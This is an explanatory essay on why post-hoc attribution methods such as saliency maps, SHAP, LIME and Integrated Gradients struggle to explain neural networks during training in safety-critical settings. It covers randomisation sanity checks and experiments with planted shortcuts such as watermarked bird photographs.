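# Explaining Neural Networks During Training in Safety-Critical Settings: Why Post-Hoc Explanation Tools Struggle

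## What it means to explain a network that is still learning

Post-hoc explanation techniques describe how a machine-learning model reached an output, using a separate method that leaves the model unchanged. The model is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples instead of hand-written rules. The best-known tools, such as saliency maps and SHAP, take a single input and give each part of it, such as a pixel, a word or a blood-pressure reading, a score called an attribution for how much it mattered to the output. A saliency map shows the attributions for an image as a heat map over its pixels.

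Post-hoc explanation tools are useful to engineers and regulators in medicine, driving and aviation, where a wrong output can injure someone and nobody can tell from a network's raw numbers why it behaves as it does. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, define post-hoc explanation as explaining a trained model. But the network an engineer has to vouch for may still be in training, due for retraining, or adapting while it runs.

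### How training changes a network

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds constants, and applies a simple non-linear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights and constants, written together as θ, are the network's parameters, and a large network has billions of them.

Training usually begins from random parameter values. The training program runs a small batch of examples through the network and computes a loss L, a number that grows as the outputs fall further from the correct answers. It then works out the gradient of the loss, which gives, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Finally it moves all the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

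θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

Here t counts the steps and η, the learning rate, sets their size. The program repeats this for many batches, often going through the whole training set several times. Each full pass is called an epoch. Every step produces a new function, although consecutive functions are usually almost the same.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the network's parameters at one moment in training. Developers keep checkpoints to restart after a crash, return to an earlier version or compare versions, and they choose one to release. When a post-hoc tool explains "the network", it is explaining a checkpoint.

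The phrase "during training" covers three situations, and the stakes differ widely between them. They are lowest in development before release. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a highly iterative process, in which developers train a model, evaluate it against criteria set beforehand and refine it until its performance meets them. No patient or passenger depends on the intermediate versions. A misleading explanation wastes the developers' time or, more seriously, lets a fault into the released version.

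Retraining after release is different because the old version already has users, and perhaps an approval. Developers may retrain on fresh data, but even with the same data the result depends partly on chance. The starting weights and the order of the examples are random, and many training programs use dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, point out that a replacement with comparable overall accuracy can decide differently about the same individual. It can also reach the same decision from different input features, which they call decision-basis multiplicity.

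In the remaining situation, the system learns in operation. Its parameters keep changing while it flies the aircraft or monitors the patient, with no pause to review each new version. The parameters that an explanation describes may therefore have changed by the time anyone reads it.

### The main attribution methods

Training and gradient-based attribution both use gradients, so they are easy to confuse. Training differentiates the loss with respect to the parameters to update them. Gradient-based attribution keeps the parameters fixed and differentiates the output with respect to the input. In the formulas below, f(x) is the network's score for input x (for example, its score for "tumour"), xᵢ is one feature of the input, and aᵢ is the attribution of that feature.

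The plain gradient is the oldest of the methods described here. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used it to draw saliency maps:

aᵢ = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

The attribution is the rate at which the score changes when the feature changes very slightly. For a colour image, they took the largest value among a pixel's colour channels.

Gradient times input multiplies that rate, with its sign kept, by the value of the feature:

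aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) explains the product as a first-order estimate of what the feature contributes compared with setting it to zero.

Both methods examine the network only in the immediate neighbourhood of the input, and this can go wrong in a simple way. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the feature gets no credit, even though it alone raised the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a neutral baseline input x′, such as a black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from there to the real input:

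aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The attribution is the average gradient along the path multiplied by the change in the feature's value. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is ½, the change is 2, and the feature receives the full attribution of 1. The attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

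SHAP comes from game theory. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the M features as players who share out a prediction, and pay each one its Shapley value:

aᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S ranges over every set of features that excludes i, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. A feature's attribution is the change in expected output when its value is revealed, averaged over all the orders in which the features could be revealed. For a linear model with independent inputs, the formula reduces to wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), the weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average.

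When inputs are correlated, "the output to expect" can mean two things. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes an interventional version, which fills in the unknown features as if they were independent of the known ones, from an observational version, which infers them from the known ones. The choice between these versions decides the outcome in the example further on.

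LIME replaces the network, near one input, with a simple model that people can read. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define the explanation as

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

where G is a class of simple models, usually linear ones, L is here the mismatch between g and the network on altered copies of the input, πₓ gives more weight to copies close to the original, and Ω penalises complexity. The method switches parts of the input off at random, records what the network outputs, and fits a small linear model whose weights serve as the attributions.

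Grad-CAM is for convolutional networks, which turn an image into a stack of feature maps, each one a coarse grid recording where some learned pattern appears. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, compute a weight for each map Aᵏ and then combine the maps:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σ over i, j of ∂f/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ  heat map = ReLU( Σ over k of αₖAᵏ )

Z is the number of cells in the grid. The heat map marks the regions containing patterns that raise the score, and the ReLU discards regions that lower it.

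### Faithful and plausible explanations

All six methods return an answer for any network of the right kind, whether it is trained well, badly or not at all, and the answer can look convincing when it is wrong. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect the model's reasoning process. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes to be the model's reasoning. They suggest that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind to have.

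Asking people whether an explanation looks right does not show whether it is faithful, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model. Finding that people work better with the explanation does not show this either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions that came with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, although the highlighted text had no bearing on what the model computed.

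Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, for instance by deleting the highest-scoring words and checking whether the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes such tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and can disagree, and treats validation as an open problem. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to training, because post-hoc tools explain a model that nobody trained to make the explanation valid. They are promoting their own alternative, a language model trained to expose its concepts. Jacovi and Goldberg's caution applies to this model too, because "inherently interpretable" is a claim to verify with the same tests used on post-hoc methods. Jacovi and Goldberg also think it pointless to demand perfect faithfulness, because any explanation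 simpler than the model loses information. They would prefer to know how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs.

### What safety assurance requires

In safety engineering, how faithful an explanation must be depends on how it will be used. McDermid and colleagues describe assurance as justified confidence in a system. For conventional safety-critical software, engineers define the requirements, refine them through design and code, and verify at each stage that the product still meets them. They cannot trace requirements through a trained network in this way, because no line of its code specifies how to recognise a pedestrian.

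Explanations can supply part of the missing evidence to a regulator before approval or to an investigator after an accident. McDermid and colleagues give them a limited role, because an attribution can show that a feature weighed heavily in a prediction but not that relying on the feature was acceptable. The people who chose the data and the design have to justify that. McDermid and colleagues also warn that presenting interpretations as more rigorous and complete than they are will encourage unjustified trust. Explanations therefore belong alongside other evidence, in the structured arguments known as safety cases or in the records of data, training and testing that aviation regulators group under learning assurance.

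This kind of confidence requires evidence that a research demonstration does not need. The evidence has to concern the version that will actually run and cover conditions that the test data may not contain. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, note that the standard test, on examples held back from the training data, supports only claims about average performance on more data of the same sort.

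### An example with two weights

A network with two parameters is enough to show how these demands come apart. Suppose that two sensors measure the same temperature, x₁ and x₂ are their readings on a convenient scale, and the model has to output the true value y:

f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

In all the data collected so far, both sensors worked, so x₁ = x₂ = y. The output is then (w₁ + w₂) times the reading, and any two weights that add up to 1 give exactly y. Checkpoint A has weights (0.9, 0.1) and checkpoint B has weights (0.1, 0.9). They produce identical outputs on every training and test example.

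The gradient of f with respect to its inputs is the pair of weights. At A, the explanation is that the first sensor matters nine times as much as the second, and at B it is the reverse. Both explanations are correct, as we can see when a sensor fails. If the true value is 1 and the second sensor drops to 0, A outputs 0.9 and B outputs 0.1, so an alarm set to sound above 0.5 would sound at A but not at B.

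D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, and compare it to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. Here the data determine the sum of the weights but not their difference. If the loss is ½(f − y)², its derivatives with respect to the two weights are (f − y)x₁ and (f − y)x₂. These are equal whenever the sensors agree, so each step of plain gradient descent moves both weights by the same amount and w₁ − w₂ never changes. A run that starts from (0.8, 0) ends at A, and one that starts from (0, 0.8) ends at B. Moving from A to B therefore requires retraining from new random weights or some disturbance, such as a stretch of data in which the sensors disagree.

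The example also shows a flaw in one common test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg note that much of the literature implicitly assumes that two models which make the same decisions must reason alike, so a method that explains them differently is unfaithful. If A and B were compared only on the collected data, this test would wrongly judge the gradient unfaithful. Sundararajan and colleagues set a more careful condition, which requires attributions to match only when two networks agree on all possible inputs, as A and B do not.

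Most of the other methods behave like the gradient. For the input (1, 1), with zero as both baseline and average, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and interventional SHAP all give (0.9, 0.1) at A and (0.1, 0.9) at B. LIME does too, if it fits both weights and treats a switched-off reading as zero. Grad-CAM does not apply because the network has no feature maps. Observational SHAP instead gives (0.5, 0.5) at both checkpoints. Each reading determines the other, so whichever sensor comes first in the order gets all the credit, and SHAP averages over the two orders.

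### Four difficulties

An explanation describes one checkpoint. If engineers file the attributions for checkpoint A and then release checkpoint B, the filed attributions will be the opposite of B's, and no change in accuracy will reveal the error. Engineers can guard against this by explaining the final version again before release, but a system that keeps learning in operation has no final version.

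Some explanations may hardly depend on what the network learned. Observational SHAP gives (0.5, 0.5) for A, for B, and even for a model with weights (1, 0), which ignores the second sensor. Chen and colleagues defend this as being true to the data, which suits a biologist who wants to know which genes carry information about a disease and does not care about one particular model. It is the wrong property for a safety engineer, who needs to understand the particular model that will run. Experiments are needed to show whether popular saliency methods are similarly insensitive to what the model learned.

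An explanation may also miss a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection with the task. Suppose x₂ is now a mark that a technician added to every record of an overheating machine, and the weights are (0, 1). The model has learned nothing about temperature, yet observational SHAP still attributes half of the result to the thermometer. The gradient would expose the fault here, where a reader knows what each of the two inputs stands for. In an image with a million pixels, someone has to recognise the shortcut in a blurry heatmap, possibly without knowing that there is one to look for.

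Finally, attributions do not determine the next update, because they depend on the current parameters and an input, while the update also depends on the next batch of data, its correct answers and the learning rate. Suppose checkpoint A is trained on a new example in which the sensors disagree, x = (0, 1), with a learning rate of 0.5. The explanation of A is the same whatever the true value is, but the second weight rises from 0.1 to 0.55 if the true value is 1 and falls to 0.05 if it is 0.

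### The cost of explaining many checkpoints

An obvious response is to recompute explanations as training proceeds. One method, described in *Reasoning Stabilization Point* (2026), recomputes attributions for a fixed set of probe inputs after every epoch, so that any difference comes from the model and not from the choice of examples.

The amount of computation varies widely with the method. A gradient map takes one backward pass through the network, and Grad-CAM takes one forward pass and part of a backward one. Sundararajan and colleagues estimate that Integrated Gradients needs between 20 and 300 gradient calls per explanation. Exact Shapley values require the expected output for every subset of the features, and 30 features have more than a billion subsets, so in practice SHAP tools approximate. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 altered copies of the input in one timing test of LIME,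 and reported that explaining each prediction of Inception, an image network of the time, took about ten minutes.

With 1,000 probe inputs and 100 checkpoints, an engineer needs 100,000 explanations. The plain gradient requires 100,000 backward passes, Integrated Gradients requires up to 30 million gradient calls, and LIME with 5,000 copies per explanation requires 500 million evaluations of the network. At ten minutes each, the LIME explanations would take nearly two years on a single machine. Computers have become much faster since 2016, but networks have also grown, and the ratios of computation between the methods remain the same.

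Researchers reduce the work of explaining a network during training by sampling. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) computes attributions for a language model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, at twelve checkpoints from the later stages of its training, using selected cases that the model had failed early on. This approach would miss a change that appeared and vanished between two consecutive checkpoints.

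## Randomised networks: do saliency maps depend on what was learned?

Recomputing explanations at many checkpoints is worth the computation only if the explanations change when the network does. A simple way to check is to compare explanations of a trained network with those of one that has learned nothing. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this for the popular image methods of the time in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Researchers still use and dispute the two tests they devised.

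They started with a linear model with two weights, like the one with the two temperature sensors, where changing the weights always changes the gradient. They wanted to know whether this also holds in deep networks, where nobody can work out the right explanation by hand.

### Replacing the learned weights

The parameter randomisation test replaces a network's learned weights with random ones and checks whether its saliency maps change. Adebayo and colleagues ran it on Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They divided the network into 17 blocks, randomised the top block, nearest the output, and recomputed the maps. Then they randomised the next block down as well, and continued until no learned weights remained. In a separate version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact. They also tested smaller networks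 trained on handwritten digits and on small pictures of clothes.

They used several scores to measure how closely each new map resembled the original. Spearman rank correlation compares how two maps rank the pixels, and they computed it with and without the signs of the attributions. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images patch by patch for brightness, contrast and pattern. Another score compares the directions of local edges. All of these scores are close to zero when one map is pure noise.

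The plain gradient passed the test because its maps changed as the weights did. Adebayo and colleagues also judged Grad-CAM sensitive to the weights, although its maps were about as similar to the originals, measured by SSIM, as those of the methods that failed.

Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the test. Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but discards the negative values each time it passes back through a ReLU, which gives cleaner pictures. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that picture by the coarse Grad-CAM heat map. The maps from both methods hardly changed on any network or dataset, even after every block had new random weights. For example, on a network that estimates children's ages from X-rays of their bones, Guided Backpropagation produced virtually the same map with trained weights as with completely random ones.

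In the Integrated Gradients maps, the bird in the photograph was still visible after several blocks of Inception had been randomised, and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high. When the signs were kept, however, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Gradient times input behaved in the same way.

Multiplying by the input, or by its difference from a black baseline, causes this. A pixel with the value zero scores zero whatever the network has learned, while a pixel with a large value tends to get a large score, positive or negative. Random weights scramble the signs of the scores but leave the picture's outline visible. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this without a network. They multiplied the same photograph by two unrelated sets of random numbers, and the products still resembled each other.

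Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, replied that the signs of the attributions matter and that the method passes when the test keeps them. They are right about the numerical attributions, but a heat map that shows only their size hides the changes in sign, so an engineer could still mistake an untrained network for a trained one.

### Training on shuffled labels

A network can also reach high training accuracy without learning anything useful. For the label randomisation test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained networks on them to more than 95% accuracy. The networks could do this only by memorising the examples, and they did no better than guessing on new images. The researchers then compared these networks' saliency maps with those of networks trained on the correct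 labels.

Plain gradients changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more broken up. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input changed mainly in sign, but the digit remained easy to see. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake these maps for legitimate ones. They give the example that if an explanation of a CT scan stays the same when diagnoses are assigned at random, it does not reflect the relationship between the scan and the disease.

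This failure matters more during development than the failure with random weights, since developers would not release an untrained network. A network that has memorised corrupted labels has a low training loss, and its saliency maps may look normal. But testing it on held-out examples with correct labels would expose the fault at once.

### Why untrained networks produce convincing maps

The maps that changed little after randomisation looked much like the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing program that marks abrupt changes in brightness. It needs no training data and no model. Its output can still look like an explanation, because a person would expect a bird classifier to use the bird's outline.

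Adebayo and colleagues traced the resemblance to convolution. A convolutional layer slides one small filter w across the image x and applies ReLU at every position. They studied a network that has a single such layer and adds up the results:

f(x) = Σ over i, j of ReLU( (w ∗ x)ᵢⱼ )

A one-dimensional example shows how edges arise in a saliency map. Take a row of six pixels with brightness 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, and a filter with the arbitrary weights (−2, 1), which multiplies each pixel by −2 and adds its right-hand neighbour. The five results are −1, −1, 3, −5 and −5. ReLU keeps only the 3, which comes from the two pixels on either side of the jump in brightness. The output is 3, and its gradient with respect to the six pixels is 0, 0, −2, 1, 0, 0. The saliency map marks the edge, although the filter is untrained. With the weights (2, −1), pixels inside the flat stretches score 1 and the two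 pixels at the jump score −1 and 2, so the edge stands out again.

In a uniform region, neighbouring ReLUs are either all on or all off, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge, some are on and others off, so the gradient varies between pixels. Adebayo and colleagues derived this only for a one-layer network, and tentatively suggested that something similar happens in deeper ones. In the one-layer network, even the plain gradient showed edges, although it passed the test on Inception.

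For Guided Backpropagation there is a stronger result. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that in a random three-layer convolutional network with enough filters, the method approximately returns the input image:

s(x) ≈ x

This holds for whichever class one asks the method to explain, and the resulting map is a copy of the photograph. The number of filters needed grows with filter size, which is usually small, so ordinary networks could have enough filters.

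The random weights in the parameter test are like those a network has before training, so the test in effect compares a trained network with an untrained one. If a method produces the same map for both, the map cannot show what the network learned. An engineer who plotted Guided Backpropagation maps of the X-ray network after every epoch might see almost the same picture of bones from the start and could easily mistake this for a sign that training had converged.

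### Whether the task decides the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, accept that a method unaffected by the network is useless for debugging it, but dispute that the 2018 experiments identified such methods. An image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a correct map for a trained network would highlight it, and an untrained network may respond to it too. The maps could then match even if the method were perfectly faithful. ImageNet photographs, which usually centre on one object, may have the same problem.

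They put the objection in causal terms. The task determines which images the researchers use and also what the trained network learns, so it confounds the comparison. To correct for this, they average the change in the map over several tasks that could have supplied the same image:

Λ(x) = Σ over t of [ S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′) ] · Pr(T = t | X = x)

Here S(x; Mₜ) is the saliency map for a network trained on task t, and S(x; M′) is the map for a random network. The 2018 tests are the special case in which all the tasks are natural.

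Yona and Greenfeld then built tasks in which a trained network should rely on different parts of the image than an untrained one. In one task, they erased the bottom half of the digit in half the images and trained a network to identify the incomplete digits. On an intact digit, the Guided Backpropagation map for this network differed clearly from the map for a random network. In another task, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit image. They trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify what had been added. Both reached 99% accuracy, and the maps highlighted the right object in each case.

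They also paired photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and took the label from only one. A network that reached about 77% accuracy produced maps concentrated on the relevant photograph, while a random network's maps covered both. Plain backpropagation and Guided Backpropagation passed these revised tests equally well.

This shows that Guided Backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. But the evidence is mostly example images judged by eye, and the revised test is easy to pass because one task on which the maps differ can make the average non-zero. Yona and Greenfeld themselves suspect that the condition is too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, similarly reads the original failures as evidence that a network's built-in tendencies can produce convincing maps for some combinations of method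 and task, but not as proof that the method ignores the weights in general.

This distinction matters for judging a method, but it helps someone monitoring a particular network less. If the maps from the trained and random networks match on the task at hand, they carry no information about what the network learned on that task, whether the method or the task is the cause.

### How noise and surviving layers affect the scores

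A more technical objection concerns the plain gradient's success. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that SSIM rewards noise. For patches A and B taken from the same place in two maps, it contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C₂ is a small constant. If the attributions are random and unrelated, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. A program that ignored the network and printed fresh noise each time would therefore get one of the best possible scores. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so some of their apparent sensitivity may come from this.

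Binder and colleagues also argue that randomising from the top down should leave a faithful map partly unchanged. If the lower layers, which keep their learned weights, do not respond to a patch of grass, no weights above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should give the grass a score near zero before and after randomisation. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay influential. If one group of inputs to a neuron is at least ten times as strong as another group of the same size, their formula gives the weaker group about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one under new random weights.

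Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unaltered. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34, which has these connections, its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores. The explanation should therefore have changed little, because the network itself had.

They then compared the methods with a different test on 1,000 ImageNet images. They blurred the 30 regions that each map rated highest, one after another, and measured how far the network's score fell. Guided Backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. So did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes shares of the output score back through the network. Some of the researchers had helped to invent LRP, which did poorly in the randomisation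 test, but the argument about noise does not depend on their involvement. They concede that blurring has a weakness too, because it produces images unlike those the network learned from.

The point about surviving lower layers is weaker when every block has new weights, and Adebayo and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation's maps stayed the same even then. But the scores are not a sound basis for ranking saliency methods. Binder and colleagues would keep the test only as a yes-or-no check for whether randomisation has some effect.

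### Revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the measurement in two ways. Smooth MPRT averages the maps over about 50 slightly noisy copies of each input before comparing them, so that a method gains less from being noisy. As expected, gradient methods did worse. Efficient MPRT does not compare the two maps at all. It measures how much more disordered the maps become when the whole network is random:

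q = ( ξ(ê) − ξ(e) ) / ξ(e)

Here e is the map for the trained network, ê is the map for the random one, and ξ is the entropy of a histogram of the attribution values. A positive result means the random network's map is more disordered, as it should be.

With this score, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient, reversing the 2018 order. The repair was incomplete, because Hedström and colleagues found that in some settings purely random attributions still ranked slightly above Grad-CAM or a version of LRP. They also rated the reliability of the original test and both revisions on a scale from 0 to 1, with results from about 0.52 to 0.74. All the explanation methods scored poorly in absolute terms. Every method's explanations changed at least somewhat under randomisation, so all of them passed the yes-or-no check, which therefore doesn't help an engineer choose between them.

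Whether an explanation method passes the randomisation test can still depend on which similarity score is used. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes an image network that produces its own explanation map. After full randomisation, the map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, where 1 means the same pattern, so the method would fail by that score. Two other measures showed that the map had changed. The rank correlation between the image patches had turned negative, and the top tenth of patches overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is misleading here because two smooth maps with no negative values score high almost regardless of where their peaks lie.

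Other researchers have changed the procedure, so a method that passes in one paper may not pass in another. *Playing the network backward* (2026) keeps the top-down cascade but omits SSIM because of the objections to it. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises only the last three layers and treats the result as a supplementary diagnostic. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) re-initialises ten randomly chosen layers and, in a separate test, shuffles the image's pixels to check that the map responds to the image.

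Results also vary with the kind of network. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found that conclusions about images do not carry over directly to text. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested networks that both locate and name objects, a task that matters in autonomous driving. They applied Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and smoothed versions of both to three detectors, and judged the maps on 15 images.

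The detector mattered more than the explanation method. Randomising the weights of EfficientDet-D0 removed the structure from its saliency maps. The maps for SSD, an older detector, turned into edge drawings, and Guided Backpropagation on Faster R-CNN produced a checkerboard pattern that SSIM scored as similarity. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so Guided Backpropagation discards nothing there and gives the plain gradient. Padmanabhan and colleagues are inconsistent about what counts as a pass. They pass every combination when they look for any change in the maps, but pass only EfficientDet-D0 in their conclusion. Even so, a team that replaces one detector with another cannot assume that its explanation tool will work as before.

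### Why passing is not enough

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy and reporting checklist, treats both randomisation tests as necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass them and still be uninformative for the job at hand. In the extreme case, a method that produces only noise could pass. A small adjustment can also be enough. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) makes gradient times input and LRP pass by comparing the gradients for all possible labels and setting some pixels' scores to zero. This may improve the maps, as the paper suggests, but passing alone does not establish that they show what the network relies on. To test that, researchers need a network whose reliance they already know, which is the purpose of tests with planted shortcuts.

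In the example of the two temperature sensors, which has no noise, observational SHAP gave (0.5, 0.5) for both checkpoints, A and B. If we replace their weights with random ones, such as (0.3, −0.7), the output for the input (1, 1) becomes −0.4, which observational SHAP divides into (−0.2, −0.2). The attributions have changed, so the method passes a yes-or-no test of whether they depend on the parameters. However, it still gives the same attributions for A and B, which behave differently when a sensor fails.

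Retraining usually produces differences of this kind between two working networks, but the randomisation tests compare a working network with one that no longer works. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* therefore calls for checks that disrupt the network less.

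## Watermarked bird photographs: do attributions follow a shortcut as it is learned?

When a network is trained on ordinary photographs, we cannot know in advance which features it will rely on. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) notes that an outline of the bird is not the correct attribution map for a bird classifier, because the network may also use the background. To avoid this problem, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, added a shortcut to bird photographs and made it the only feature that could help the networks classify the images. They also computed attributions during training to see whether they reflected what the networks had learned so far.

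### How random labels force a network to use a shortcut

Adding a watermark to every photograph of one species is not enough to test whether attributions follow a shortcut, because the network might learn the watermark, the bird or both. Zhou and colleagues found this problem in an earlier dataset, where dogs and birds appeared against different kinds of background. A network could classify those images well using either the animal or the background alone, so nobody could say which a correct explanation should highlight.

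Their solution was to make the bird useless. They took photographs of two species, labelled 0 and 1, kept each label with probability r and flipped it otherwise. With r = 0.5 this amounts to tossing a coin for every photograph, and the new label has nothing to do with the species. They then altered every photograph whose new label was 1, for example by adding a watermark, and left the others alone. The best accuracy that a network can expect from the bird is

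p* = max(r, 1 − r)

which is 50% when r = 0.5, while the watermark allows 100%. Memorising the coin tosses, as networks did in the label randomisation test, would not help with new images. Luck is not a realistic explanation either. With 200 test images, the chance of guessing at least 190 correctly is about 10⁻⁴⁴. Any network that scores above 95% must be using the watermark.

The network may classify an unaltered image by noticing that the watermark is missing. Zhou and colleagues therefore count attributions in both altered and unaltered images over the whole area where an alteration could appear, which they call the joint effective region.

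### The attribution share

To score an explanation, they add up the sizes of the attributions inside a region F, ignoring their signs, and divide by the total for the image:

Attr%(F) = Σ over i in F of |aᵢ| / Σ over all i of |aᵢ|

Suppose an image has five pixels with attributions 3, −1, 0.5, −0.5 and 0, and the watermark covers the first two. The absolute values inside the watermark region add up to 4 and the total is 5, so Attr% is 80%. A map with equal scores everywhere would get 40%, because the region contains two of the five pixels, so Attr% has to be compared with the size of the region. If the network uses only the watermark, a faithful map should score close to 100% however small the region is.

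### Results for fully trained networks

Zhou and colleagues chose bird species that an earlier network had often confused and collected 1,200 new photographs of each from Flickr. They used five alterations that could plausibly enter a dataset by accident: blurred edges, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colours, a stripe of random pixels, and a watermark reading "IMG" followed by four digits. They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks from random weights, each on a random pair of similar species and a random alteration. Of these networks, 70% exceeded 95% accuracy on test images altered in the same way.

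They explained these accurate networks with the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), Grad-CAM, LIME and a version of SHAP that estimates Shapley values from gradients. No method was consistently close to 100%. SHAP did best, with an average share of 69% where the region covered 40% of the image. An even spread would have scored 40% there, so SHAP was about halfway between that and a perfect score. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM, which had passed the original randomisation test, did worse.

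The maps often showed a watermark's influence better when it was present than when it was absent. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network assigns one label when it detects the watermark and defaults to the other when it doesn't. A method like LIME, which alters parts of the image, can hide a watermark easily but is unlikely to create one. An engineer may therefore get a misleading explanation of a negative result, such as "no tumour", even when the same tool works on positive results.

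In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) put a red square on training images of sheep but not cows, and the network then classified many sheep without the square as cows. For one of these errors, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep. It could not highlight the square, because the square was not in the image. Bacha and George found the square by tracing the prediction back to influential training images and computing which pixels in those images mattered.

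### Attributions at intermediate epochs

Zhou and colleagues also computed the attribution share at intermediate epochs of each training run and plotted it against test accuracy. With r = 0.5, accuracy above 50% can come only from the alteration. As accuracy rises, the network must be relying more on the alteration, so the attributions should move into the altered region.

A simplified calculation gives an idea of how large the movement could be. Suppose that at some checkpoint the network recognises the alteration correctly in a share q of the test images and guesses on the rest. Its expected accuracy is p = q + (1 − q)/2, so q = 2p − 1. Suppose also that an ideal explanation puts all the attribution inside the region when the network uses the alteration, and spreads it evenly when the network guesses. For a region covering 40% of the image, this gives:

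| Test accuracy | Images where the network uses the alteration | Ideal Attr% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 40% |
| 60% | 20% | 52% |
| 75% | 50% | 70% |
| 95% | 90% | 94% |

On this scale, SHAP's average of 69% would suit a network with about 74% accuracy, although the networks it explained had all passed 95%.

Of the 25 combinations of method and alteration, only SHAP on watermarks showed a consistent increase as accuracy rose. The other trends were mild or noisy. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the methods mostly fail to reflect the network's growing reliance on the alteration.

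An engineer who did not know about the alteration would have seen test accuracy climb from 50% to more than 95%. This would have looked like success because the test images were altered in the same way. Only the heat maps could have revealed the problem, but for most combinations the share of attribution in the altered region (Attr%) changed little or erratically. The engineer also could not have calculated Attr% without knowing where the shortcut was.

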